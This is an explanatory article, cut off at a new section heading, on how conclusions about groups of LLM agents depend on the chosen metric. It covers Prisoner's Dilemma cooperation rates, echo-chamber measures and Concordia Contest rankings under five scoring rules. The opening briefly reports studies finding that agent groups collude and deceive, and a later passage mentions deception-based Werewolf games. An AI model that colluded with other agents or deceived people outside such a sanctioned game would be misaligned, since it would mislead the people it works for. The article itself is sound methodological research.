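# How Findings About Populations of AI Agents Depend on the Choice of Metric

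## Effects, constructs and metrics

A population of AI agents is a set of AI systems that researchers study as a group, whether the systems interact or are only compared with one another. Most agents in recent studies run on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text in reply to text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as such a model plus a harness. The harness is code that writes the model's prompt, reads its answer and carries out the action. Researchers place these agents in games, markets, debates and simulated social networks. Some want to know how AI systems will behave when many of them interact, and others use the agents as inexpensive stand-ins for people. Both report that groups of agents cooperate, collude, polarize, deceive or grow alike.

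Researchers measure properties such as polarization and cooperation indirectly, by recording what the agents did, deciding what to count, and turning the counts into a number. The construct is the property they want to know about, and the metric is the rule that turns recorded behaviour into a number representing it. A scoring rule combines many outcomes into one score or ranking, as Elo ratings do for chess players. An effect is a difference or association that a study reports. It is metric-dependent if its sign, its significance, the order of the things it compares or the shape of its curve changes under another defensible metric for the same construct. A metric that nobody would accept as a measure of cooperation is not defensible, so a different result under that metric does not make an effect on cooperation metric-dependent.

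### From a log to a claim

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues had LLM agents play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

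Suppose two agents play one run of this game, where a run is one complete simulation or game. Both cooperate for six rounds. The second agent defects from round seven onward. The first agent keeps cooperating for two more rounds and then defects as well.

The first choice is how to code each of the twenty passages in this run's log as cooperation or defection. Suppose the second agent's reply in round seven discusses both options but names neither. If the software records a defection by default, the cooperation rate is 14 of 20, or 70%. If the analyst discards the reply, the rate is 14 of 19, or about 74%. Researchers seldom report this step. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected 27 papers from eight leading journals that used LLMs to measure social concepts, and only four explained how they converted the model's free text to a category or number.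 One team discarded items that triggered a content filter. Another kept asking the model until it gave a number.

Next comes the metric. The most common one is the share of agents that cooperate in a round, which Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, write for a population of N agents as

X(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[aᵢ(t) = C],

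where aᵢ(t) is agent i's action in round t and the bracket counts 1 for cooperation and 0 for anything else. Averaged over the ten rounds of the example, this gives the 70% above. But the two agents cooperated *with each other* in only 60% of rounds, and in the last round neither cooperated at all. Their average payoff was 2.5 points per round, against the 3 that steady cooperation would have earned. They made the same choice as each other in 80% of rounds, and this last number is a measure of coordination, which need not go along with cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), groups of three agents played ten rounds, and cooperation collapsed towards the end while the agents' choices grew more alike. They converged on defecting.

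The third choice is how to average across runs. Suppose a second run breaks off after two rounds in which both agents defected. Pooling all the agents' choices, which weights each choice equally, gives a cooperation rate of 14 out of 24, or 58%. Averaging the two runs' rates, which weights each run equally, gives 35%. A paper that reports "the mean cooperation rate" may have done either.

The last step is the claim, which is usually broader than the metric supports. "These two agents cooperated in 70% of choices under this prompt" describes a result, while "LLM agents are cooperative" attributes a trait to the agents. Yet *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) points out that, in simulated commerce, the environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers later attribute to the agent. Ye and colleagues sort claims by ambition and require more evidence at each level. An exploratory probe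 only suggests that a pattern is possible, a mechanism claim gives a reason for it, and a policy claim recommends acting on it. Their list of things to vary covers prompts, memory, networks and models, but not measurement, which they assign to a later stage of evaluation.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced the problem of measuring things they could not observe long before anyone simulated a society. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Anyone can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety requires other evidence, because it might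 measure academic ambition instead. In their example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the student is, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, so the ambition interpretation is hard to defend.

Ye and colleagues interpret the cooperation rate as a measure of "prosocial tendency", but they also report a result that gives reason to doubt this interpretation. When both agents (running on the model gpt-5.2) received the same persona as a bullet list instead of plain prose, the cooperation rate dropped by 76 percentage points. Cronbach and Meehl's rule is that scores are weak evidence of anyone's typical behaviour if a passing influence can change them over a wide range.

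A metric may give inconsistent results when a measurement is repeated, or it may give consistent results but measure the wrong thing. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements with the same metric agree. Convergent validity is agreement between *different* measures of the same construct. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) puts both on one continuum, which runs from agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible (reliability) to agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible (validity). Scoring the same game logs twice with the same software therefore tests only reliability.

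Campbell and Fiske also required that a measure *not* agree strongly with measures of other things, which they called discriminant validity. Their classic example of a test that fails this requirement is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated just as strongly, or more strongly, with the subtest of the same kind from a test of general mental alertness (0.31 to 0.48). The scores therefore gave no grounds for treating social intelligence as a separate ability. A similar problem has occurred with LLMs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows that when researchers use factor models from psychology to extract general "capabilities" from many benchmark scores, the result is often a proxy for model size.

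Two measures can also agree because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method of measuring it, either of which can affect the score. They reprint data from 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. Classmates' ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of a trait correlated with a word-association test of *the same trait* at only 0.10 to 0.16. Most of the agreement among the ratings came from asking the same classmates, so it is weak evidence that some children are better behaved in general. The same problem can arise when one language model labels a transcript for both trust and cooperation, since the two labels may match only because the same model wrote them. Separating the effects of trait and method requires measuring several traits by several methods, and Campbell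 and Fiske set out the resulting correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Researchers currently do little to define the concepts they measure or to check their measures. Desai and colleagues counted 50 measurement tasks in the 27 papers they reviewed. For 29 of these tasks, the researchers did not define the concept beyond a word or short phrase. The most common check by far was comparison with another measure of the same concept, and eight tasks had no reported check.

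### How a change of metric can change a finding

The choice of metric matters most when it reverses the sign of an effect, because nearly every claim has a direction. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had LLM agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma on the networks of an earlier experiment with human players, and compared the curve of simulated cooperation over time with the human curve. Then they replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. In one condition, where the links between players changed every round and some players had many more neighbours than others, this brought the simulation closer to the humans by one metric and moved it further away by another. The typical error per round (the root mean squared error) fell from 0.079 to 0.070, but the correlation between the two curves also fell, from 0.440 to 0.325. Both metrics are reasonable. Error measures how close the simulation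 is to the human level of cooperation, while correlation measures whether the two curves rise and fall together. Anyone who claims that random players make the group "more human-like" therefore has to specify which kind of similarity they mean.

A difference in size alone is less worrying, since metrics in different units rarely give the same magnitude. In a second simulation, Ye and colleagues let 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation post to their neighbours in a social network for 15 rounds. They measured the resulting echo chamber by stance assortativity, the tendency of agents to interact with others of similar opinion, and by the share of all interaction that stays on one side of the issue. When agents saw ten recommended posts instead of five, assortativity rose from 0.247 to 0.277 and the same-side share from 0.542 to 0.568, both significantly. Either metric is enough to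 support the claim that longer feeds strengthen the echo chamber. The size of the effect matters when someone must weigh it against drawbacks, for instance to decide whether a platform should shorten its feeds.

In the same simulation, the researchers changed who occupied the best-connected positions. Several differences between arrangements were significant for the same-side share, which was 0.759 with supporters of regulation in those positions and 0.690 with opponents there, but none was significant for assortativity. One likely reason is that assortativity, as network scientists usually define it, subtracts the same-side contact expected by chance given how active each side is, whereas a raw share includes it. Well-connected supporters have a lot of contact with other supporters even if they don't prefer them. Still, losing significance under a second metric is weak evidence that a finding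 depends on the metric, because a noisier metric will miss real effects. The proper comparison is between the two estimated effects, with their uncertainty, on a common scale. Significance matters mainly for claims that an effect exists.

Which model or design ranks best can depend on the metric. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests how well LLM agents reproduce published experiments on people, the agent that most often reached the original conclusions was not the one that came closest to the original effect sizes. *CoopEval* (2026) notes that in general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss, an agent's performance can only be judged against a given population. The benchmark therefore reports both an agent's mean payoff across all opponents and its evolutionary "fitness", which estimates how it would fare if users kept switching to the agents that do better. An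 agent that exploits weak opponents can have a high mean payoff but score lower on fitness as those opponents disappear.

The shape of a curve matters for claims about tipping points and for forecasts. Suppose groups of five agents decide independently, and each agent's probability of cooperating rises in even steps from 0.5 to 0.9. The cooperation rate then rises in a straight line. The chance that all five cooperate is the fifth power of that probability, so it goes from 0.03 to 0.08, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.59. Someone who plots only unanimous cooperation will see it rise sharply, even though no agent's behavior changed suddenly.

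### When one population responds more than another

Suppose a treatment, such as a new instruction, raises cooperation from 10% to 20% in population A and from 40% to 60% in population B. Which population responded more?

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation before and after | 10% → 20% | 40% → 60% |
| Difference | 10 points | 20 points |
| Ratio, after to before | 2.0 | 1.5 |
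| Relative fall in defection | 11% | 33% |
| Odds before and after | 0.11 → 0.25 | 0.67 → 1.50 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Which population responded more depends on the metric, even though every calculation is correct. B had the larger change in percentage points, but A had the larger ratio. The ranking by ratio also reverses if defections are counted instead of cooperations, with B then showing the larger relative change. The odds of cooperating (the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting) multiply by 2.25 in both populations, so the two responded equally on that scale.

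The claim that cooperation rose in both populations holds on any scale that preserves the order of the rates, because 20% stays above 10% and 60% stays above 40%. But changing the scale can change the size of the gap between 10% and 20% relative to the gap between 40% and 60%. The claim that one population "responds more" compares those gaps, so it has no definite meaning until someone names a scale and justifies it.

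Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made this point about memory experiments. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another. Loftus argued that response probabilities are interesting only for what they reveal about some underlying quantity, so anyone interpreting an interaction must specify how the probability maps onto that quantity. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre trip, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes for a driver going 40 km/h but about 14 minutes for one going 60 km/h.

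Some comparisons survive every change of scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues distinguish interactions that a monotonic transformation can remove from those that it cannot, which are the ones where the lines cross. Suppose A had gone from 30% to 40% and B from 20% to 60%. B's rise would then include the full range of A's, so no order-preserving scale could make A's rise the larger. The comparison also survives if one population rises and the other falls. The lines in the original example don't cross, so which population changed more still depends on the scale.

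Statistical convention does not settle which metric to use, as Rohrer and Arslan (2021) show in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*. They simulated a company in which a mentoring programme cuts resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among staff on site. In percentage points, the programme works better on site (13.9 against 3.4). In relative terms, it works better for remote staff, whose risk falls by 76% against 30%, and the same is true on the log-odds scale of a standard logistic regression. They note that psychologists tend to read the interaction off the regression coefficient, while an editorial in a leading sociology journal told authors never to do so. Rohrer and Arslan would choose the scale according to the decision being made. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should count resignations, and so use percentage points. If it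 instead wants to know whose underlying dissatisfaction the programme reduces, perhaps because conditions are about to change, it has reason to prefer the log-odds, provided it believes the model behind them.

Comparisons between AI models require the same care. Ye and colleagues found that changing the persona format opened a gap in cooperation of 76 points in gpt-5.2, about 36 in gemini-2.5-flash and about 1 in deepseek-v3.2, and they conclude that sensitivity varies between models. A change of metric is unlikely to reverse the contrast between 76 and 1, unless deepseek-v3.2 cooperates at a rate of almost exactly 0% or 100%, where it has little room to move. It could more easily reverse the contrast between 76 and 36. A 36-point shift from 64% to 100% would be an infinite change in odds, while a 76-point shift from 12% to 88% would be a finite one, so ranking these two models requires their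 starting rates as well as their gaps.

### What populations add

The problems described so far can also arise with single agents, or with people filling in questionnaires. Interacting groups add others, and the first is working out how much evidence a study has. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that because agents read and answer each other, a small variation in one agent's output cascades through the rest of the run. Thirty runs of a two-agent, ten-round game contain 600 choices. If the choices were independent and half of them cooperative, the standard error of the cooperation rate would be √(0.25/600), about 2 percentage points. If, at the other extreme, all the choices within each run were the same, the 600 choices would hold no more information than 30 coin tosses, and the standard error would be √(0.25/30), about 9 points. Weaker dependence also increases the error. If the choices within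 a run correlate at ρ and each run has m of them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so with twenty choices per run, a correlation of just 0.1 nearly triples the variance.

Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating repeated observations of one experimental unit as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes it as having one unit and observing it a million times. The guide recommends reducing each independent run to one number and analysing those numbers, as Ye and colleagues do with 30 runs per condition. Simulating more agents in a run is no substitute for more runs. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated 625 agents on a lattice, a grid in which each agent has four neighbours, and plotted several of their results from a single run. However, they repeated their analysis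 of how agents react to neighbours over 20 runs and got nearly the same curves, which supports their account of those reactions.

Group properties also lack agreed definitions. Cronbach and Meehl noted that this problem blocks validation even for individuals. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that words such as "teamwork" and "collective decision-making" carry human connotations that a simulation may not warrant. A population might be called polarized because its opinions lie far apart, because it has split into two camps, or because its camps no longer talk to each other. Two researchers who use different definitions can measure correctly and disagree about whether polarization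 rose, with each being right under their own definition.

A group average can hide what the members do. A cooperation rate of 50% could mean that everyone cooperates at random half the time, or that half the members always cooperate and the rest never do. In the experiment that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used as their benchmark, human players on the lattice cooperated 36.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation across individuals of 17.0 percentage points. The LLM agents had a fairly similar average of 29.1%, but their standard deviation was 6.9 points, so they differed from one another much less than the people did. The decision rules also differed, in that agents and people on the lattice who had just defected responded to cooperative neighbours in opposite directions.

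To compare the full spread of individual behaviour, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which individuals' cooperation rates would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. On the network where some players had many more neighbours than others, the distance between the agents and the human players was 0.091. A simulated crowd in which everyone cooperated with the same probability, set to the human average, was closer to the human players, at 0.074. The researchers interpreted this as a shortfall in the agents' human-like variety. But the Wasserstein distance can never be smaller than the gap between the two averages, which was also 0.091, since the average cooperation rate was 0.405 for the people and 0.314 for the agents. The standard deviations were nearly equal, at 0.158 for the people and 0.148 for the agents. In this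 condition, the distance therefore reflects the agents' lower average cooperation and is not evidence that they varied less.

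## Ranking agents in the Concordia Contest under five scoring rules

A contest ranks AI agents, so the main question is whether a different scoring rule would change their order. The Concordia Contest took place at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Its organisers later published rankings of the same agents under five scoring rules, and the results of a final round in which six agents played each other. The agent that won the final had placed anywhere from 2nd to 13th in the first round, depending on the rule.

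### The contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. Teams had to build an agent that could cooperate with strangers in situations it had not met before. The organisers ran the agents in Concordia, a text-based simulator. Agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language, and a Game Master, which also relies on a language model, decides what happens. The five kinds of social situation were friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each, players gain from cooperating but have some reason not to.

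Twenty-five teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams could distinguish their agents only through the harness, the code around the model. The rankings also include a baseline called rational_agent, for a total of 26 agents.

In the first round, the organisers ran each agent in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In some, copies of the agent made up most of the group, and in others, a single copy joined a group of background players that the organisers had designed. The teams' agents did not meet each other in this round, so an agent that "beats" another in the rankings presumably scored higher in the same scenario. The five agents with the highest Elo ratings then advanced to a cross-play round, where they met each other and the baseline.

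### The five rules

Elo gives each agent a rating r. When agents A and B meet, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)),

which is one half if the ratings are equal. After each result, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant, usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, a win over an equally rated opponent is worth 16 points. A win over a much weaker one is worth very little, because the rating already predicted it.

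The next three rules come from voting theory. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) propose treating each task or game as a voter whose ballot ranks the agents from best to worst. The margin of agent A over agent B is the number of ballots that rank A above B minus the number that rank B above A.

Copeland's method gives an agent one point for every opponent over which it has a positive margin and half a point for every tie. The size of the margin does not affect the score.

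Ranked Pairs uses the size of each winning margin. It sorts all pairs of agents from the largest margin to the smallest, then goes down the list, placing each winner above the loser and skipping any result that would contradict the order so far.

Iterative Maximal Lotteries is based on an imaginary game. Two players each name an agent, and a player who names A against B receives A's margin over B. If one agent beats all the others, both players should name it. If no such agent exists, a player does best by choosing at random, with probabilities that prevent the opponent from coming out ahead on average. The agents with a positive probability form the top level. The method then removes them and repeats the game with the rest to find the next level. Within a level, the agent with the higher probability ranks higher.

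Smith and colleagues describe their fifth rule, Evaluation without Aggregation, only briefly and call it experimental. The organisers ran each scenario several times. Most rankings first average an agent's scores over these runs, but this rule treats each run as a separate election by Iterative Maximal Lotteries.

These rules can rank agents differently even when applied to the same results. Suppose each pair of three agents meets 100 times. A beats B 60 to 40, B beats C 80 to 20, and C beats A 55 to 45, so the agents form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

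| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Elo | B, A, C |
| Copeland | all three tied |
| Ranked Pairs | A, B, C |
| Maximal lottery | A (0.67), C (0.22), B (0.11) |

When all pairs meet equally often, Elo ratings fitted to the full set of results follow total wins, so B (120) ranks above A (105) and C (75). Copeland's method ties all three, because each has beaten one opponent. Ranked Pairs first places B above C (a margin of 60), then A above B (20), and skips C's win over A (10) because it contradicts those two placements. In the maximal lottery for a three-agent cycle, each agent's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B's large win over C therefore helps A, because only C beats A. All four answers are calculated correctly, but the methods differ in how much a large win counts and in how they treat a result that conflicts with the others.

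### The published rankings

The table shows where the six finalists placed among all 26 agents in the first round, and among themselves in cross-play. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | "Ranked Pairs" | Without aggregation | Cross-play, Elo | Cross-play, voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
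| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 | 6 |

The overall winner, taehun_cgcal, has the widest spread of first-round places. It falls from 4th under maximal lotteries to 13th under Evaluation without Aggregation. Both use the same voting rule and differ only in whether the organisers averaged repeated runs before comparing agents. An agent that scores 0.9 once and 0.3 twice has a higher average than an agent that scores 0.4 every time, but it loses two runs out of three. Something like this may have happened to taehun_cgcal, but that is a guess without the run-level scores.

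The leading agents' Elo ratings are much closer than their places suggest. In the first round, in2ai_megamind had 1588 points and taehun_cgcal 1564. By the formula above, this 24-point gap gives the leader an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.06)), or about 53%. An advantage this small would reach two standard errors only after more than 800 independent comparisons, or about 60 runs of each of the 14 scenarios. Even the 176-point gap between first and last place gives the first-place agent an expected score of only 73% against the last.

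The number of agents that beat the baseline also depends on the scoring method. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page reports that 15 submissions did better than the best baseline, which matches the Elo table. But when Smith and colleagues modelled the agents' scores directly, adjusting for the difficulty of each scenario, only five agents were significantly better than rational_agent.

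Parts of the paper's text conflict with its tables. Smith and colleagues write that taehun_cgcal was never among the top five in the first round, but it was 4th under two rules and joint 2nd under a third. They also write that the top three agents were consistently the strongest under all ranking methods. This is true of the cross-play round, where the top three are the same and in the same order under every rule. In the first round, only in2ai_megamind is in the top three under every rule, and super_agent is 3rd under Elo but 6th under Copeland's method. The rankings are described more accurately in an appendix, which states that the voting rules produce the same leader but differ from second place down.

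The ranking labelled "Ranked Pairs" is also doubtful. In the Copeland table, in2ai_megamind beat all 25 other agents. Ranked Pairs always puts such an agent alone in first place, because no result could place another agent above it, but the "Ranked Pairs" table has it tied with super_agent. The scores in that table also add up to 325, which is the fixed total for the Copeland scores of 26 agents (one point for each of the 325 pairs). Ranked Pairs scores, as Lanctot and colleagues define them, have no fixed total. The paper at one point cites the same table for Evaluation without Aggregation, so the table may contain Copeland scores calculated from separate runs. If so, taehun_cgcal's 8th place is a second sign that it does worse when the runs aren't averaged, and its true place under Ranked Pairs is unknown.

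The choice of rule also determined which agents could win. Only the top five reached cross-play, and hgyun_loss_aversion, which later finished third, took the fifth spot by 4 Elo points. If the organisers had selected finalists by Evaluation without Aggregation, the eventual champion would not have qualified. Selecting them by maximal lotteries would have replaced hgyun_loss_aversion with xaurish_v2v_agent.

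### New rules and new opponents

Both the scoring rule and the games changed between taehun_cgcal's 13th place and its victory. Cross-play consisted of new games against new opponents. Either change could alter the ranking, so the scoring rule alone may not explain the difference. The tables make it possible to vary the rule and the games separately for the six finalists, who form 15 pairs. The count below leaves out the doubtful "Ranked Pairs" table from the first round.

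| What changes | Pairs that switch order, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Elo to maximal lotteries, first round | 2 |
| Elo to Copeland, first round | 3 |
| Elo to Evaluation without Aggregation, first round | 2 (and one becomes a tie) |
| Elo to any of the three voting rules, cross-play | 2 |
| First round to cross-play, Elo throughout | 8 |
| First round to cross-play, maximal lotteries throughout | 6 |
| First round to cross-play, Copeland throughout | 3 |

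For these six agents, the ranking usually changed more between rounds than between scoring rules. Under Elo, more than half of the pairs of agents switched order from one round to the next. Copeland's method was the exception, because its ranking changed no more between rounds than it differed from Elo's in the first round.

Much of the change in the rankings comes from the fall of in2ai_megamind. Its team describes an agent that uses the history of play to pick the "expert" personality best suited to counter its opponents. Such an agent might do well against background players and less well against strong agents from other teams. By contrast, taehun_cgcal looks for common ground with the other players while considering its own expected profit. These differences are a plausible explanation for the reversal, but the contest did not test it.

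Chance may also explain some of the switches. The top five agents were within 26 Elo points of each other in the first round, so some pairs would probably have switched even in a repeat of the round against the same opponents. The leader of a close field has also usually had some luck, which is unlikely to recur in full. The eight switched pairs therefore overstate the effect of the new opponents by an unknown amount. The comparison also covers only the finalists. In the full field, a change of rule could move an agent by nine places, and nobody knows how the other 20 agents would have done in cross-play.

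In cross-play, in2ai_megamind came last under Elo, 26 points below the baseline, but all three voting rules put it 4th, ahead of both super_agent and the baseline. The disagreement comes from the size of the wins rather than from a cycle, since each finalist beat everyone below it in the voting order. In the Ranked Pairs software that the organisers used, an agent's score is the sum of all margins among itself and the agents below it, so subtracting the next agent's score gives the combined margin by which the higher agent beat those below it. That margin was 4 votes for in2ai_megamind's two wins, while super_agent beat the baseline alone by 11. Copeland's method counts the two narrow wins as full victories. Elo gives them little weight and also depends on how badly an agent lost to the top three, which was probably enough to put in2ai_megamind last.

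The prizes followed the cross-play order, which is the same for the top three under every rule, so taehun_cgcal's win in this final is a robust finding. The first round gives mixed support to the broader claim that it was the most cooperative submission.

### Elo or a voting rule?

Smith and colleagues kept Elo as their main rule because it is simple and widely used. Unlike scores from the voting rules, a difference in Elo ratings can also be converted into a predicted win rate. The 24 points between first and fourth place correspond to a win rate of 53%, so the two agents are nearly level. A Copeland score of 25 against 23 does not show how close the individual contests were.

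The main objection to Elo is that one number per agent cannot represent a cycle. If three agents beat each other by equal margins, as in rock-paper-scissors, Elo rates them equally and predicts even odds for every game between them. The Concordia rankings may contain a cycle. The maximal-lottery table puts super_agent, xaurish_v2v_agent and taehun_cgcal on one level, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25. Three agents can share a level like this only if they beat each other in a cycle or are all tied head to head.

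Elo can also fail when there is no cycle. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with three agents and five events. C beats A in three events and B in three, while A beats C in two and B in four. C beats each rival in most events, but A and C have six wins each, so Elo rates them equally. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) shows that Elo does not always give the highest rating to an agent that beats every other, and proposes a rating method that does. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, raise the same objection to public leaderboards that rank chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo.

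Near-copies of an agent can also distort the ratings. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because the many close games against B pull the ratings of A and C together. The Concordia organisers disqualified entries that overlapped significantly, which guards against deliberate copying but not against teams independently producing similar designs.

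Supporters of voting rules also point out that scores from different tasks are often not comparable. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with Nash averaging, a method that ranks agents by their scores on the tasks an adversary would pick. On raw scores from 54 Atari games, the adversary would put all its weight on the skiing game because scores there are below −10,000. In Concordia, a coin gained by haggling has no obvious equivalent in a strike. Smith and colleagues also reported scores rescaled to run from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum, but a tenth of the range may still be harder to gain in one scenario than in another. This is a good argument against averaging scores but a weaker one against Elo, which, like voting rules, uses only who beat whom. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Elo has no information about the task. Elo pools all results,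 so a scenario with more comparisons has more influence. Under a voting rule, the evaluator can decide how many votes each scenario gets.

Some voting rules always rank an agent first if it beats every other agent. Others guarantee that if two separate sets of tasks have the same winner, the combined set does too. No deterministic rule can do both. Maximal lotteries can because they return probabilities, and Lanctot and colleagues prefer them for that reason.

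Khalaf and colleagues show that a small change in the mix of voters can greatly change a maximal lottery. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to both of its rivals, while the preferences of Spanish-speaking users form a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the lottery puts all its probability on model 1. At 49%, model 1 gets only about half, and a rival that previously had zero probability gets almost all the rest. They propose choosing the lottery that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible mixes. The 14 Concordia scenarios are also a chosen mix, which could reasonably have included more haggling or fewer strikes.

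One way to choose between rules is to test how well their rankings predict games that were left out of the ranking. Lanctot and colleagues did this with 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, played by people online. They ranked the players from about 28,000 games and compared the rankings with the results of the other 3,000. Not every voting rule did better than Elo. Copeland's method made significantly fewer errors, but Borda, which awards points for each place on a ballot, made significantly more.

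The Concordia results allow a small test of the same kind. Leaving out in2ai_megamind, the first-round Copeland ranking puts the other five finalists in the order in which they finished cross-play. Elo misorders three of the ten pairs among those five, two involving taehun_cgcal and one between super_agent and hgyun_loss_aversion. This agrees with the Diplomacy result, but it is one tournament with six agents, and five of them were selected by Elo.

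More data may also make the choice of scoring rule less important. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight language models on 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which a hidden minority tries to deceive the other players. Elo, Copeland and Ranked Pairs all produced the same order, and the full data contained no cycles. But random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each on average. A cycle in a small contest can therefore be an accident of sampling, which may explain why three agents share a level in Concordia.

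*Game Arena* also supports the finding that the choice of game and opponents can affect a ranking more than the scoring rule does. All three rules produced the same ranking for Werewolf, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first, but that model also led at chess and came eighth out of ten at poker. Organisers with a limited budget may learn more by adding scenarios and opponents than by adding scoring rules. However, recalculating a ranking under other rules takes almost no effort, and it would have shown the Concordia organisers that the cut-off for the final fell in a part of the table where the rules gave different results.

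## Sudden jumps and the thresholds used to score them

A cut-off can also make a gradual change look sudden. Researchers have debated this mostly for language models of increasing size, but the same problem affects claims about what happens as groups of agents grow.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters scored well above chance. The paper collects dozens of such cases. If abilities appear without warning, researchers cannot use tests on small models to predict what larger ones will do, which matters most when the ability is dangerous.

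Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the metric. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As with unanimous cooperation in a group of independent agents, the chance that all L tokens of an answer are correct is p^L, where p is the chance for each one. For ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers entirely correct | Wrong tokens per answer |
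|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the exact-match rate rises more than eightfold. Small test sets make the jump even sharper. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, a model gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time.

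Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the models' answers fixed but replaced exact match with token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that would have to change, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, appeared under just two metrics. These were exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives one point if the model's most probable option is correct and nothing otherwise.

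The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. The formula is only an approximation, as the paper acknowledges, because the tokens of an answer are not independent. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact match can hide steady progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss (a continuous measure of how little probability they gave the correct answer) fell while the benchmark scores stayed near chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where answers are too short for errors to compound.

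Multiple-choice scores can jump for a different reason. A model may steadily give the correct option more probability for a long time without scoring a point, then start scoring on many questions at once when that option becomes more probable than the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the general case as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous score, τ is a threshold and A is the reported ability. Exact match and multiple-choice grade are still sensible metrics for someone who needs the whole answer to be right, but a jump in either is poor evidence that the model itself changed abruptly.

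### A threshold that survived

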